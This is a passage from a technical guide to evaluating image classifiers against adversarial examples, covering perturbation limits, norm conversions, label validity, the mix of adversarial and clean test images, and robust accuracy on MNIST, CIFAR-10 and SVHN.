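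*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to the benchmark, warns that seemingly minor differences in code can greatly change how robust a model appears, and advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. It also lists the attacks that performed best across nine networks: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD. The list includes none of the six standard attacks in its original form, though APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The older attacks remain useful for reproducing earlier adversarial sets, but the evidence favours adding at least one of the newer ones to any new test of a model built to resist attack.

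## Choosing how much each image may change

FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD need a value of ε to run. If ε is very small, the attacks find few errors even in a fragile model. If it is too large, some altered images no longer show their original class, so a model that changes its answer may be right. Testers usually take ε from earlier papers. The common L∞ values are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10. SVHN has no settled value.

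### Pixel scales

Papers state ε either on a scale from 0 to 1 or on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. Dividing by 255 converts the second to the first, so ε = 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 255 converts the first to the second, so 0.3 becomes 76.5. If a tester enters 8 in a program that expects values from 0 to 1, the program allows any change to the image, while entering 0.031 in a program that expects values from 0 to 255 allows almost no change.

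Many networks also standardize their inputs, subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.031 in the standardized value changes the original pixel by only about 0.008, or 2/255. The tester therefore has to apply the limit before this step or divide ε by the standard deviation.

Saving images to files can also break the limit, because pixel values are rounded to whole brightness levels. An ε of 8/255 is exactly 8 levels, but an ε of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, which rounds to 13, slightly more than the tester meant to allow. Rounding towards the seed's value avoids this.

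### Where the usual values come from

The usual L∞ limits come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their models against changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted the limits to reflect how similar two images look, but did not test either limit with human viewers. RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses limits already established in the literature, including 8/255 for its CIFAR-10 ranking.

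The limit for MNIST can be almost ten times larger because most of its pixels are close to black or white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so a cutoff at 0.5 would still recover the digit. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate shades, and a change of 0.3 could remove much of the contrast between an animal and its background.

Common L2 limits are 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) used both to compare a new training method with that of Mądry and colleagues. Models trained with the new method kept an accuracy of 87.2% on MNIST and 67.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% and 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' method. RobustBench also uses 0.5 for its L2 ranking on CIFAR-10.

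RobustBench has no SVHN ranking. *detecting adversarial samples*, the code that Feinman and colleagues published for their detection study, uses a value of 0.13 for SVHN. A tester needs that value to rebuild the study's images. For a comparison with CIFAR-10 results, 8/255 makes more sense, since the two datasets have images of the same size.

| Dataset | L∞ limit | Same limit on the 0-to-255 scale | L2 limit |
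|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | No standard; 0.13 in the detection study's code | About 33 | No standard |

Researchers have argued over departures from these values. DEEPSEC, a benchmark of attacks and defences, used ε values of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and went as high as 0.6 in one test. In *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful*, posted on the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) objected that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.1. Five of the recent CIFAR-10 papers that Carlini listed did not test a range of sizes. Three of these used 8/255 and two used less.

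The benchmark's maintainer replied that the field had no uniform standard and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used changes of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini answered that the Goodfellow experiment examined how linearly networks behave and did not evaluate defences. Carlini also argued that it was unfair to judge a model trained to resist changes of 8/255 by its performance at 32/255.

On any dataset, the upper limit for ε is 0.5. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier then gives every image the same label, and its accuracy is about 10% if there are ten equally common classes. A robust accuracy far above 10% at ε = 0.5 or more therefore means that the attack is failing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone.

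### Converting between L∞ and L2

A full sign step changes each of an image's d pixel values by ε. Its L2 length is therefore

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √(d × ε²) = ε√d

An MNIST image has d = 784 values, so √d is 28. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. If every value changes by the conventional L∞ limit, the total change has an L2 length of 8.4 on MNIST (28 × 0.3) and 1.74 on CIFAR-10 (55.4 × 8/255).

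Both lengths are well above the conventional L2 limits, but those L2 limits still allow some changes that the L∞ limits forbid. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attack on CIFAR-10 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, sixteen times the L∞ limit of 8/255. It can change only 254 of the image's 3,072 values by 8/255 each. If it changes every value equally, it can change each by about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Robust accuracy under one norm therefore cannot be used as a substitute for robust accuracy under the other.

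A change within an L∞ limit of ε has an L2 length of at most ε√d, and clipping pixels to the valid range can only shorten it. Dividing a reported L2 length by √d therefore gives the smallest ε that could have produced it.

### Recovering ε from a published table

For each attack, Feinman and colleagues reported the average L2 norm of the changes and the model's accuracy on the altered images. Each cell below gives the norm, computed on pixel values from 0 to 1, followed by the accuracy.

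| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22; 5.87% | 2.74; 7.03% | 7.08; 3.29% |
| BIM-A | 2.62; 0.00% | 0.48; 0.57% | 0.83; 0.00% |
| BIM-B | 5.37; 0.00% | 2.14; 0.57% | 6.56; 0.00% |
| JSMA | 5.00; 2.70% | 3.45; 0.20% | 2.96; 0.32% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 4.71; 0.79% | 2.70; 0.89% | 2.37; 0.87% |

FGSM takes a full sign step, so its row gives the best estimate of ε. The published code makes it possible to check the estimates:

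| Dataset | FGSM length | Smallest possible ε | ε in the code | Length of a full step at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.22 | 0.222 | 0.30 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| SVHN | 7.08 | 0.128 | 0.13 | 7.21 |

On the two colour datasets, the estimates are within 2% of the values in the code. On MNIST, the reported length of 6.22 is much shorter than a full step, as expected for images with so many pure black pixels, which cannot get any darker. Moving about 55% of the pixels by the full 0.3 and leaving the rest unchanged would give the same length.

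The CIFAR-10 setting is about 1.6 times the conventional 8/255, and the SVHN setting is about four times as large. Near-zero accuracy in this table is therefore not directly comparable with accuracy at 8/255.

The limit was larger than necessary for BIM on SVHN. The code uses steps of 0.01, and one full step has a length of 0.55. BIM-A's average length of 0.83 therefore suggests that a typical image caused an error after one or two steps, while reaching the limit would take 13.

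The L∞ limit does not apply to JSMA or the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. Both can change a pixel value by as much as 1, so an L2 length of 5.00 requires at least 25 changed values on average. Images from these attacks belong in a varied test suite, but a tester who reports robust accuracy at L∞ ε = 0.3 has to leave out any that exceed that limit.

Feinman and colleagues wrote that they altered only images that the model had classified correctly, but the script in *detecting adversarial samples* alters the whole test set, computes accuracy and the average length of the changes over all of it, and then drops the misclassified originals. For this reason alone, anyone rerunning the script should expect figures slightly different from the paper's.

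### Putting attacks on an equal footing

The simplest way to compare attacks is to give them all the same ε under the same norm and count the errors. This suits the four sign-based attacks, but the result depends on the value chosen. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just above ε = 0.3, the limit they had used in training. Plotting accuracy against a range of ε values shows this drop, which a test at 0.3 alone would miss, and whether accuracy falls as far as it should when ε becomes very large.

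A tester can instead adjust each attack's settings until the average L2 length is the same. This allows few-pixel attacks to be compared too, but attacks with the same average can change images in very different ways. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' FGSM and Carlini-Wagner changes had almost the same average length, 2.74 and 2.70, but FGSM changed no value by more than 0.05, whereas Carlini-Wagner changed a few values by a large amount. The average also doesn't show how much the length varies between seeds. An attack that always makes changes of length 1 has the same average as one that alternates between 0.1 and 1.9, but under a limit of 0.5 the first finds no errors and the second may find many.

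The third approach records the smallest change that causes an error for each seed. Suppose these changes have L2 lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3 for five images. The model then still classifies three of the five correctly at ε = 0.5, and one at ε = 1. The same list gives the accuracy at every limit, so the tester doesn't have to choose ε in advance. The lengths are only upper bounds, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

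An untargeted attack may also end in a wrong class that is far from the original image. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks* shows this with a CIFAR-10 image of a ship.

 

Most of the attacks compared in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) pushed an image of a ship towards the "airplane" class, while the paper's own attack reached the "dog" class with a much smaller change.

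### Random noise as a control

Feinman and colleagues made one noisy image for every adversarial one, to rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would fool the model. For FGSM and BIM, they added Gaussian noise, scaled so that its average L2 length matched that of the attack. For JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, they counted the pixels the attack had altered and set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value.

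| Dataset | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on adversarial images, by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 97.2% | 0.00% to 5.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0.20% to 7.03% |
| SVHN | 92.2% | 79.2% | 0.00% to 3.29% |

Noise lowered the models' accuracy by only a few points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the direction of the adversarial changes must account for nearly all the errors. On SVHN, noise alone lowered accuracy by 13 points. Direction still matters far more than size there, but this drop is another sign that the SVHN changes were large.

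In their later detection study, Xingjun Ma and colleagues matched the noise to the attack's L2 norm for each image instead of on average, which is a stricter control when an attack's changes vary a lot in size, as BIM-A's do. Neither method matches the L∞ norm. About a third of the values in Gaussian noise exceed its standard deviation in magnitude, so noise with the same L2 norm as an FGSM change will alter many pixels by more than ε. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel would match both norms, apart from the effects of clipping.

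### When the original label no longer holds

Testers give an altered image the label of its seed. If the alteration has turned a 3 into a 5, they count the right answer, "5", as an error and the wrong answer, "3", as a success.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to make images whose true class changes while the model's answer stays the same, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

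Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a changed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
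| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The conventional limit of 0.3 therefore does not guarantee that an MNIST digit keeps its class. But these figures do not measure the share of bad labels in an ordinary adversarial set, because the researchers were trying to change what people saw. FGSM and PGD are designed to change the model's prediction, and against an undefended model they can usually do so without turning one digit into another.

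The distinction matters more for models built to resist attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of the MNIST test set correctly under any change up to ε = 0.4. On their 100 program-made images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, agreement fell to 12%. The guarantee was correct, but it covered changes that altered the digit. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), also used 40 evaluators and found that models more robust to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with people less often on images like these.

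L2 limits have the same weakness, because a tester cannot tell from the length of a change whether it has erased a stroke. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST model remained fairly accurate under L2 changes of 4.5, but they noted that some of the resulting images could confuse a person. Feinman and colleagues' FGSM changes were longer, at 6.22, yet a faint texture over a whole digit can leave it easy to read.

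A better measure of distance would help, but nobody has a perfect one. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when two images look just noticeably different. None matched those judgements well, including measures based on a neural network's internal response. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

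### How often CIFAR-10 labels fail

Tramèr and colleagues, citing *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), say that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10. That is about three times the conventional limit, but below the 33/255 that Feinman and colleagues used on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 result is a reason to inspect the SVHN images, but it doesn't prove that their labels are wrong, because house numbers may be easier to read through noise than small photographs are.

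The conventional limit itself has been the subject of one small human study.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) began with a model that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

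The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognizable object of that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. A model with 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore have to give the "right" label to images in which people cannot see the object. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

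The three labellers were a small and unrepresentative panel, all from the research team. They averaged under 90% accuracy on the unaltered versions, so some of the images were hard to begin with. The attacks also targeted a highly robust model. Such a model tends to misclassify an image only when it starts to look like something else, so attacks on an ordinary network at 8/255 probably produce far fewer invalid images. The problem grows as models improve, because invalid images make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

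Software-testing tools rely on the same assumption about labels. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four tools that generate test images, and scored how natural the images looked separately from how many errors they caused. They measured the size of each change and also used LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal responses to them. These measures can help a tester find suspicious images, but only people can decide whether the original label still applies. For a large set, several people can label a random sample without seeing the original images, and the tester can report how often they choose the original label.

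### Is 8/255 too large?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object to 8/255 for a different reason. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that changes that large are unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect them, so a real attacker would rarely get the altered images past a defended system.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. Adversarial changes that look random to the eye leave clear signals in these patterns. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to tell altered images from clean ones. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. If an attack succeeds every time and the detector misses 7% of its images, 7% of the attacks get through.

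They tested this on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network every time, but the random forest caught every altered image. No FGSM, BIM or PGD images got through either. The minimum-norm attacks were much harder to detect, and 42.67% of Carlini-Wagner images and 53.33% of DeepFool images got through. The detector did less well on clean images. Its reported score for AutoAttack implies about 23 false alarms for every 300 attacks caught, which would be a nuisance in a system that receives mostly clean images.

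This is good evidence that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who has to avoid detection, but weaker evidence that 8/255 is the wrong limit. AutoAttack still performed poorly against the detector when Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller limits on ImageNet and on photographs of faces, which suggests that the pattern of its changes matters as well as their size. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to fool the classifier and the detector at once, and Xingjun Ma and colleagues note that earlier work had shown other detectors to be vulnerable to attack.

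The main reply is that a worst-case test checks whether any change within the limit makes the model fail on an image whose class has not changed, so the test doesn't have to imitate a stealthy attacker. A model that labels a cat as a truck is wrong even if the photograph has a visible scratch, and it is still wrong if a detector can spot the change. Croce and colleagues had already described uses for this kind of robustness outside security, including transfer learning, where developers adapt a trained model to a new task, and making a model's decisions easier to interpret. They also call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

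Which side is right depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating the risk to a system that screens its inputs should include the detector and let the attacker try to evade it. A stress test of the classifier alone does not need a lower ε just because the altered images are easy to detect. However, the 727 invalid images are a reason to check the labels and to report results at smaller limits, such as 2/255 and 4/255, as well as at 8/255.

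## Choosing how many adversarial examples to add

After choosing ε, a tester must decide how many adversarial examples to add to the original test set, S0. Published ratios of adversarial to original images range from about 0.1 to 4, so some augmented test sets contain mostly ordinary images and others mostly altered ones. Researchers have not settled on a standard ratio. The choice matters because several common scores depend on the size and mix of the set, and can change a great deal while the model stays the same.

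### Designs in use

The simplest design adds one altered copy of every original image, a ratio of 1. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues ran each attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images and added the results to the originals, making a separate set of 20,000 images for each attack. Each network therefore had five test sets: the originals alone, and the originals combined with the FGSM, BIM, JSMA or Carlini-Wagner images. Comparing the four augmented sets with each other is fair because they are the same size, but comparing any of them with the originals alone is less fair because the augmented set has twice as many images.

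Other researchers pool several attacks in one adversarial set. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, a method for finding likely errors among unlabelled images, used the same four attacks as DeepGauge. A full run would give four altered copies of each original, a ratio of 4. They reported how many images the attacks produced in 12 hours:

| Dataset | Network | Images in S0 | Full run | Images produced | Ratio |
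|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 39,854 | 3.99 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 39,705 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 4.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 26,032 | 104,128 | 104,037 | 4.00 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 26,032 | 104,128 | 8,000 | 0.31 |

The two small sets are for VGG-16, the largest network in the study, which has 7,242 neurons compared with 698 for ResNet-20 and 258 for LeNet-5. Under a time limit, the size of the set depends on how fast the attacks run on each network. On CIFAR-10, altered images make up 80% of the augmented set for ResNet-20 but only 44% for VGG-16, so the different proportions alone could explain a difference between the two networks' results on these sets.

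In their study of surprise, Kim and colleagues started with the 10,000 original images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 from each of five attacks in turn: FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. The set grew to 15,000 images, and the ratio of adversarial to original images rose from 0.1 after the first step to 0.5 after the last. This shows how a score responds as the set becomes more varied, but the result for each attack depends on its place in the order. Carlini-Wagner images came last, so they could add only what the other four attacks had not covered. To judge one attack by itself, a tester has to start again from the original images.

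*DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024), a coverage study on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, gives two different sizes for its adversarial sets. In the description of the set-up, each adversarial set is as large as the original test set, S0. In the main coverage experiment, the size is 30% of S0, which is 3,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 7,810 for SVHN. Both statements can be true if Missaoui et al. generated full sets and then drew 30% from each.

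They also write that they added the attacks cumulatively, which would bring the ratio to 1.2 after four attacks, yet their results have a separate column for each attack. The scores suggest separate sets. Neuron boundary coverage counts the neurons that at least one image has pushed outside their usual range, so it cannot fall as images accumulate. For LeNet-1 it is 46.01% in the FGSM column and 41.66% in the PGD column, and no single order of the four attacks would make the scores rise for every network. Most likely, each attack was added at a ratio of 0.3 to its own set. But one network's neuron coverage is lower with BIM images than on S0 alone, so either the table contains an error or that set left out part of S0.

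### Keeping the size constant

A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds images, a basic requirement according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). A larger set therefore has an advantage whatever it contains. The advantage can be large for criteria that report a count with no upper limit rather than a percentage, a distinction made in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). One such criterion counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons. If nearly every image produces its own pattern, doubling the number of images nearly doubles the count.

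In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) objected to the one-to-one design because a rise in coverage after adding adversarial examples may be due to the number of images rather than to the attack. They split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and found that adding the second half, unaltered, raised one coverage score more than adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner images did.

To fix this, they built test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. For each attack, they made 500 sets each of 100, 500 and 1,000 images. They chose each set's adversarial share at random between 0 and 100%, and also drew its images at random. Among sets of the same size, set size therefore cannot explain any link between the adversarial share and the coverage score. The three sizes gave similar results, with clearer trends in the larger sets.

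Chen and colleagues also measured the share of images that came from an attack separately from the share that the model gets wrong, two figures that other studies often merge. Suppose a set of 1,000 images has 600 altered images and 400 unaltered ones, and the model gets 540 of the altered images and 8 of the unaltered ones wrong. The adversarial share is 60%, but the share of errors is 54.8%.

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) used a narrower range. They drew 1,000 MNIST test images at random, then made six more sets of the same size by replacing 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the images with FGSM images generated at ε = 0.3.

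Replacement also has a drawback, because each altered image replaces an unaltered one and the score reflects both the gain and the loss. A tester who wants to keep all of S0 can instead build a second augmented set, adding as many control images to S0 as there are adversarial images in the first. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models. It first compares the original inputs with the originals plus adversarial ones, notes that this comparison ignores the size of the test suite, and then adds noisy inputs to the originals as a control. On image datasets, the noisy images described in the discussion of ε could serve as the control.

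Papers with constant-size sets usually state the adversarial share, s, instead of the ratio, r. If r compares the altered images with the unaltered ones in the set, the two are related by

s = r / (1 + r)

Ratios of 0.3, 1 and 4 correspond to shares of about 23%, 50% and 80%. A share of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 0.11.

### Why equal numbers are hard to reach

A set of 10,000 images made by attacking 10,000 originals rarely contains 10,000 adversarial examples. For an altered image to count, the model has to label the seed correctly and the altered copy wrongly. The accuracies that Feinman and colleagues reported show how many FGSM images would meet both conditions:

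| Dataset | Images in S0 | Clean accuracy | Correctly classified seeds | FGSM images that cause an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 98.7% | 9,870 | about 9,290 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 82.6% | 8,260 | about 7,680 | 0.77 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 92.2% | about 24,000 | about 23,200 | 0.89 |

Published totals can show whether researchers met the first condition, attacking only correctly classified seeds. Feng and colleagues almost certainly also attacked seeds that their ResNet-20 already mislabelled, because their total was 40,000 images. At one image per seed for each of four attacks, correctly classified seeds alone could produce that total only if the network labelled all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The ResNet-20 that Chen and colleagues used had an accuracy of 91.45%, which would leave 9,145 seeds and at most 36,580 images.

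The shortfall grows as models become more robust. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench results given earlier, clean accuracy is 93.6% and robust accuracy at 8/255 is 75.28%. The attacks succeed on the difference, 18.32% of the test set, or 1,832 images. In general,

seeds that yield an adversarial example = images in S0 × (clean accuracy − robust accuracy at ε)

This formula connects the two budgets. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 90% and robust accuracies of 80%, 70% and 50% at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Attacks at these three sizes produce adversarial examples from 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 seeds. A tester who has fixed ε therefore cannot also expect to get 10,000 adversarial examples from 10,000 different seeds.

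### Filling the gap

Several methods will bring the number up to the size of S0, but they change what the set measures.

The most common choice is to keep the failed attacks. The model's accuracy on the set then measures how well it withstood the attack, but the number of images no longer equals the number of errors the attack found. The robust model above, for example, would correctly label most of the images in a set of 10,000 attacked ones.

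If the tester also keeps seeds that the model already mislabelled, the set includes errors that the attack did not cause. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model mislabelled 17.4% of the unaltered test images, so an attack that changed nothing would appear to produce errors on 17.4% of its images. These errors make little difference to the total when the attack is strong, but they can account for most of it when the attack is weak or ε is small.

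A tester can also reuse seeds by running more attacks, aiming at more target classes or starting PGD from more random points. Reaching 10,000 successes from 1,832 seeds would take five or six altered copies of each. The images that are easiest to attack then count several times, and those on which every attack fails do not appear. The classes can also become unbalanced. If the model confuses cats with dogs more easily than ships with trucks, cats and dogs will make up most of the set.

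Raising ε produces more errors from the same seeds, but the results then apply to a larger perturbation limit, and people are less likely to agree with the original labels. It can also hide the difference between two models. If a tester raises ε for the more robust model until it makes as many errors as the other, the two adversarial sets will be the same size, and only the ε values will show which model is more robust.

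Tests of ranking methods need a suitable ε for another reason. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) examines such a method on mixed sets of clean and adversarial images from MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing. It argues that very low accuracy on the adversarial images makes it hard to assess how well the method picks them out. If the model misclassifies nearly all the adversarial images, a method can look good simply by telling them from clean ones. If the model is as accurate on the adversarial images as on the clean ones, it may be more confident about the adversarial images, and the method may rank clean images first.

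It is usually better to accept unequal numbers of adversarial examples across attacks and report them. For Feinman and colleagues' MNIST model, the FGSM entry would list 10,000 originals, 9,870 eligible seeds and about 9,290 successes. If an experiment needs equal sizes, as a coverage comparison does, the tester can draw the same number of successes at random from each attack's results. To compare two models on the same seeds, the tester can keep only the images that both models classify correctly, though this removes some of the harder images.

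### How the ratio changes accuracy

Some testers run a model on the whole augmented set and report one accuracy. If the model gets a share c of the unaltered images right and a share a of the attacked ones, that accuracy is

(c + r × a) / (1 + r)

where r is the set-size ratio. For Feinman and colleagues' MNIST model under FGSM, c is 98.7% and a is 5.87%, so the combined accuracy would depend on the ratio as follows:

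| Ratio | Example of a study with this ratio | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Originals alone | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | Kim and colleagues, first step | 90.3% |
| 0.3 | Missaoui and colleagues, one attack | 77.3% |
| 1 | Ma and colleagues, one attack | 52.3% |
| 4 | Feng and colleagues, full run | 24.4% |

Every row with altered images uses the same model, attack and ε, so a tester could report almost any accuracy between 5.87% and 98.7% by changing only the ratio.

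Models with very different accuracy on adversarial images can also have almost the same combined accuracy. The main example in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* is a ResNet-20 with an accuracy of 96.56% on clean MNIST images and 58.17% on FGSM images. At a ratio of 1, its combined accuracy would be 77.4%, almost the same as that of Feinman and colleagues' model at a ratio of 0.3. But the ResNet-20 classifies more than half of the adversarial images correctly, while Feinman and colleagues' model classifies about one in seventeen correctly.

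The ratio of adversarial to clean images can even change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model P classifies 99% of clean images and 5% of adversarial ones correctly, while model Q classifies 90% and 30% correctly. At a ratio of 0.3, P scores higher, with 77.3% to Q's 76.2%, but at a ratio of 1, Q scores higher, with 60% to P's 52%. The two models tie at a ratio of 0.36.

The formula can also be used to check published results. Usman and colleagues report that their model's accuracy fell from 98.22% on 1,000 clean images to 88.50% after they replaced 100 of them with FGSM images. The model should classify about 884 of the remaining 900 clean images correctly. It classified 885 of the full 1,000 correctly, so it got only about one of the 100 FGSM images right. But the paper also reports 28.37% accuracy on its adversarial test set, which would have produced a combined accuracy of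 about 91.2%. Perhaps the replacements came mainly from successful attacks, or the 28.37% refers to another setting. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the paper reports the clean accuracy and the exact share of images replaced.

Testers should therefore report accuracy on S0 separately from accuracy on the attacked images, with one figure for each attack. Readers can then compute the combined accuracy for any ratio. They couldn't recover the separate figures if only the combined accuracy were reported. A combined figure would have a natural meaning if the ratio matched how often a system receives adversarial images in use, but none of the ratios above is an estimate of that.

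### How many images are enough

With separate figures, the ratio no longer affects the accuracy, but the number of attacked seeds still determines how precise it is. For n seeds drawn at random and a measured accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 seeds, 3.1 for 1,000, 1.8 for 3,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. A two-point difference between models is therefore hard to establish with 1,000 separate seeds for each. Running both models on the same seeds helps, because the tester can count the seeds on which one fails and the other does not.

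In this formula, n is the number of seeds, not the number of altered images. Four attacks on 2,500 seeds give 10,000 images, but the four copies of an image tend to succeed or fail together, so the 10,000 images carry less information than images from 10,000 separate seeds would. To measure robust accuracy for all four attacks together, every attack must start from the same seeds. Drawing a new random 1,000 seeds for each attack gives only a separate accuracy for each one.

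When computing time is short, attacking fewer seeds makes more sense than weakening the attack. The tester can calculate the margin of error from sampling, whereas a weak attack makes the model look better than it is by an unknown amount. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST model, accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher under FGSM than under the strongest PGD run. That gap is about three times the 1.9-point margin of error from running the stronger attack on only 1,000 random seeds. The sample should contain the same number of seeds from each class, or at least come from the whole test set, and the tester should draw it before seeing which attacks succeed.

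### What to record

Another tester needs the following to rebuild an augmented test set:

- the trained model, including any standardization of its inputs, and its clean accuracy
- the position of every seed in S0, and the rule for choosing seeds (all images, only correctly classified ones, or a random sample)
- the full settings of each attack: version, norm, ε, pixel scale, steps, restarts, targets, code library and random starting points
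- for each attack, the number of seeds attacked, the number of successes and the number of images kept, along with any time limit
- whether the set combines S0 with one attack, pools several or adds them in sequence, and in what order
- whether altered images join the originals or replace them, and the resulting ratio
- the altered images themselves, as saved after rounding, each with the number of its seed

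## Measuring accuracy under attack

The most direct stress test is to attack every test image and measure robust accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly both before any attack and after every attack.

Suppose a test set has ten images, and the model labels all of them correctly before any attack. Attack A fools the model on images 1 to 6, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 9. Accuracy is 40% under A and 50% under B, an average of 45%. But an attacker who can try both on each image will succeed on every image except image 10, so robust accuracy is 10%.

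The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If a third attack fools the model on no images, the average rises to 63%, although the model is no less fragile. Robust accuracy stays at 10%, and adding attacks can never raise it.

The gap is usually smaller on real models, because different attacks tend to succeed on many of the same images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives both kinds of score for several defences at ε = 8/255. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 network defended with FTA2C.

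| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.36% |
| FGSM | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞), 30 steps | 52.22% |
| Worst result for each image across the rows above | 49.73% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

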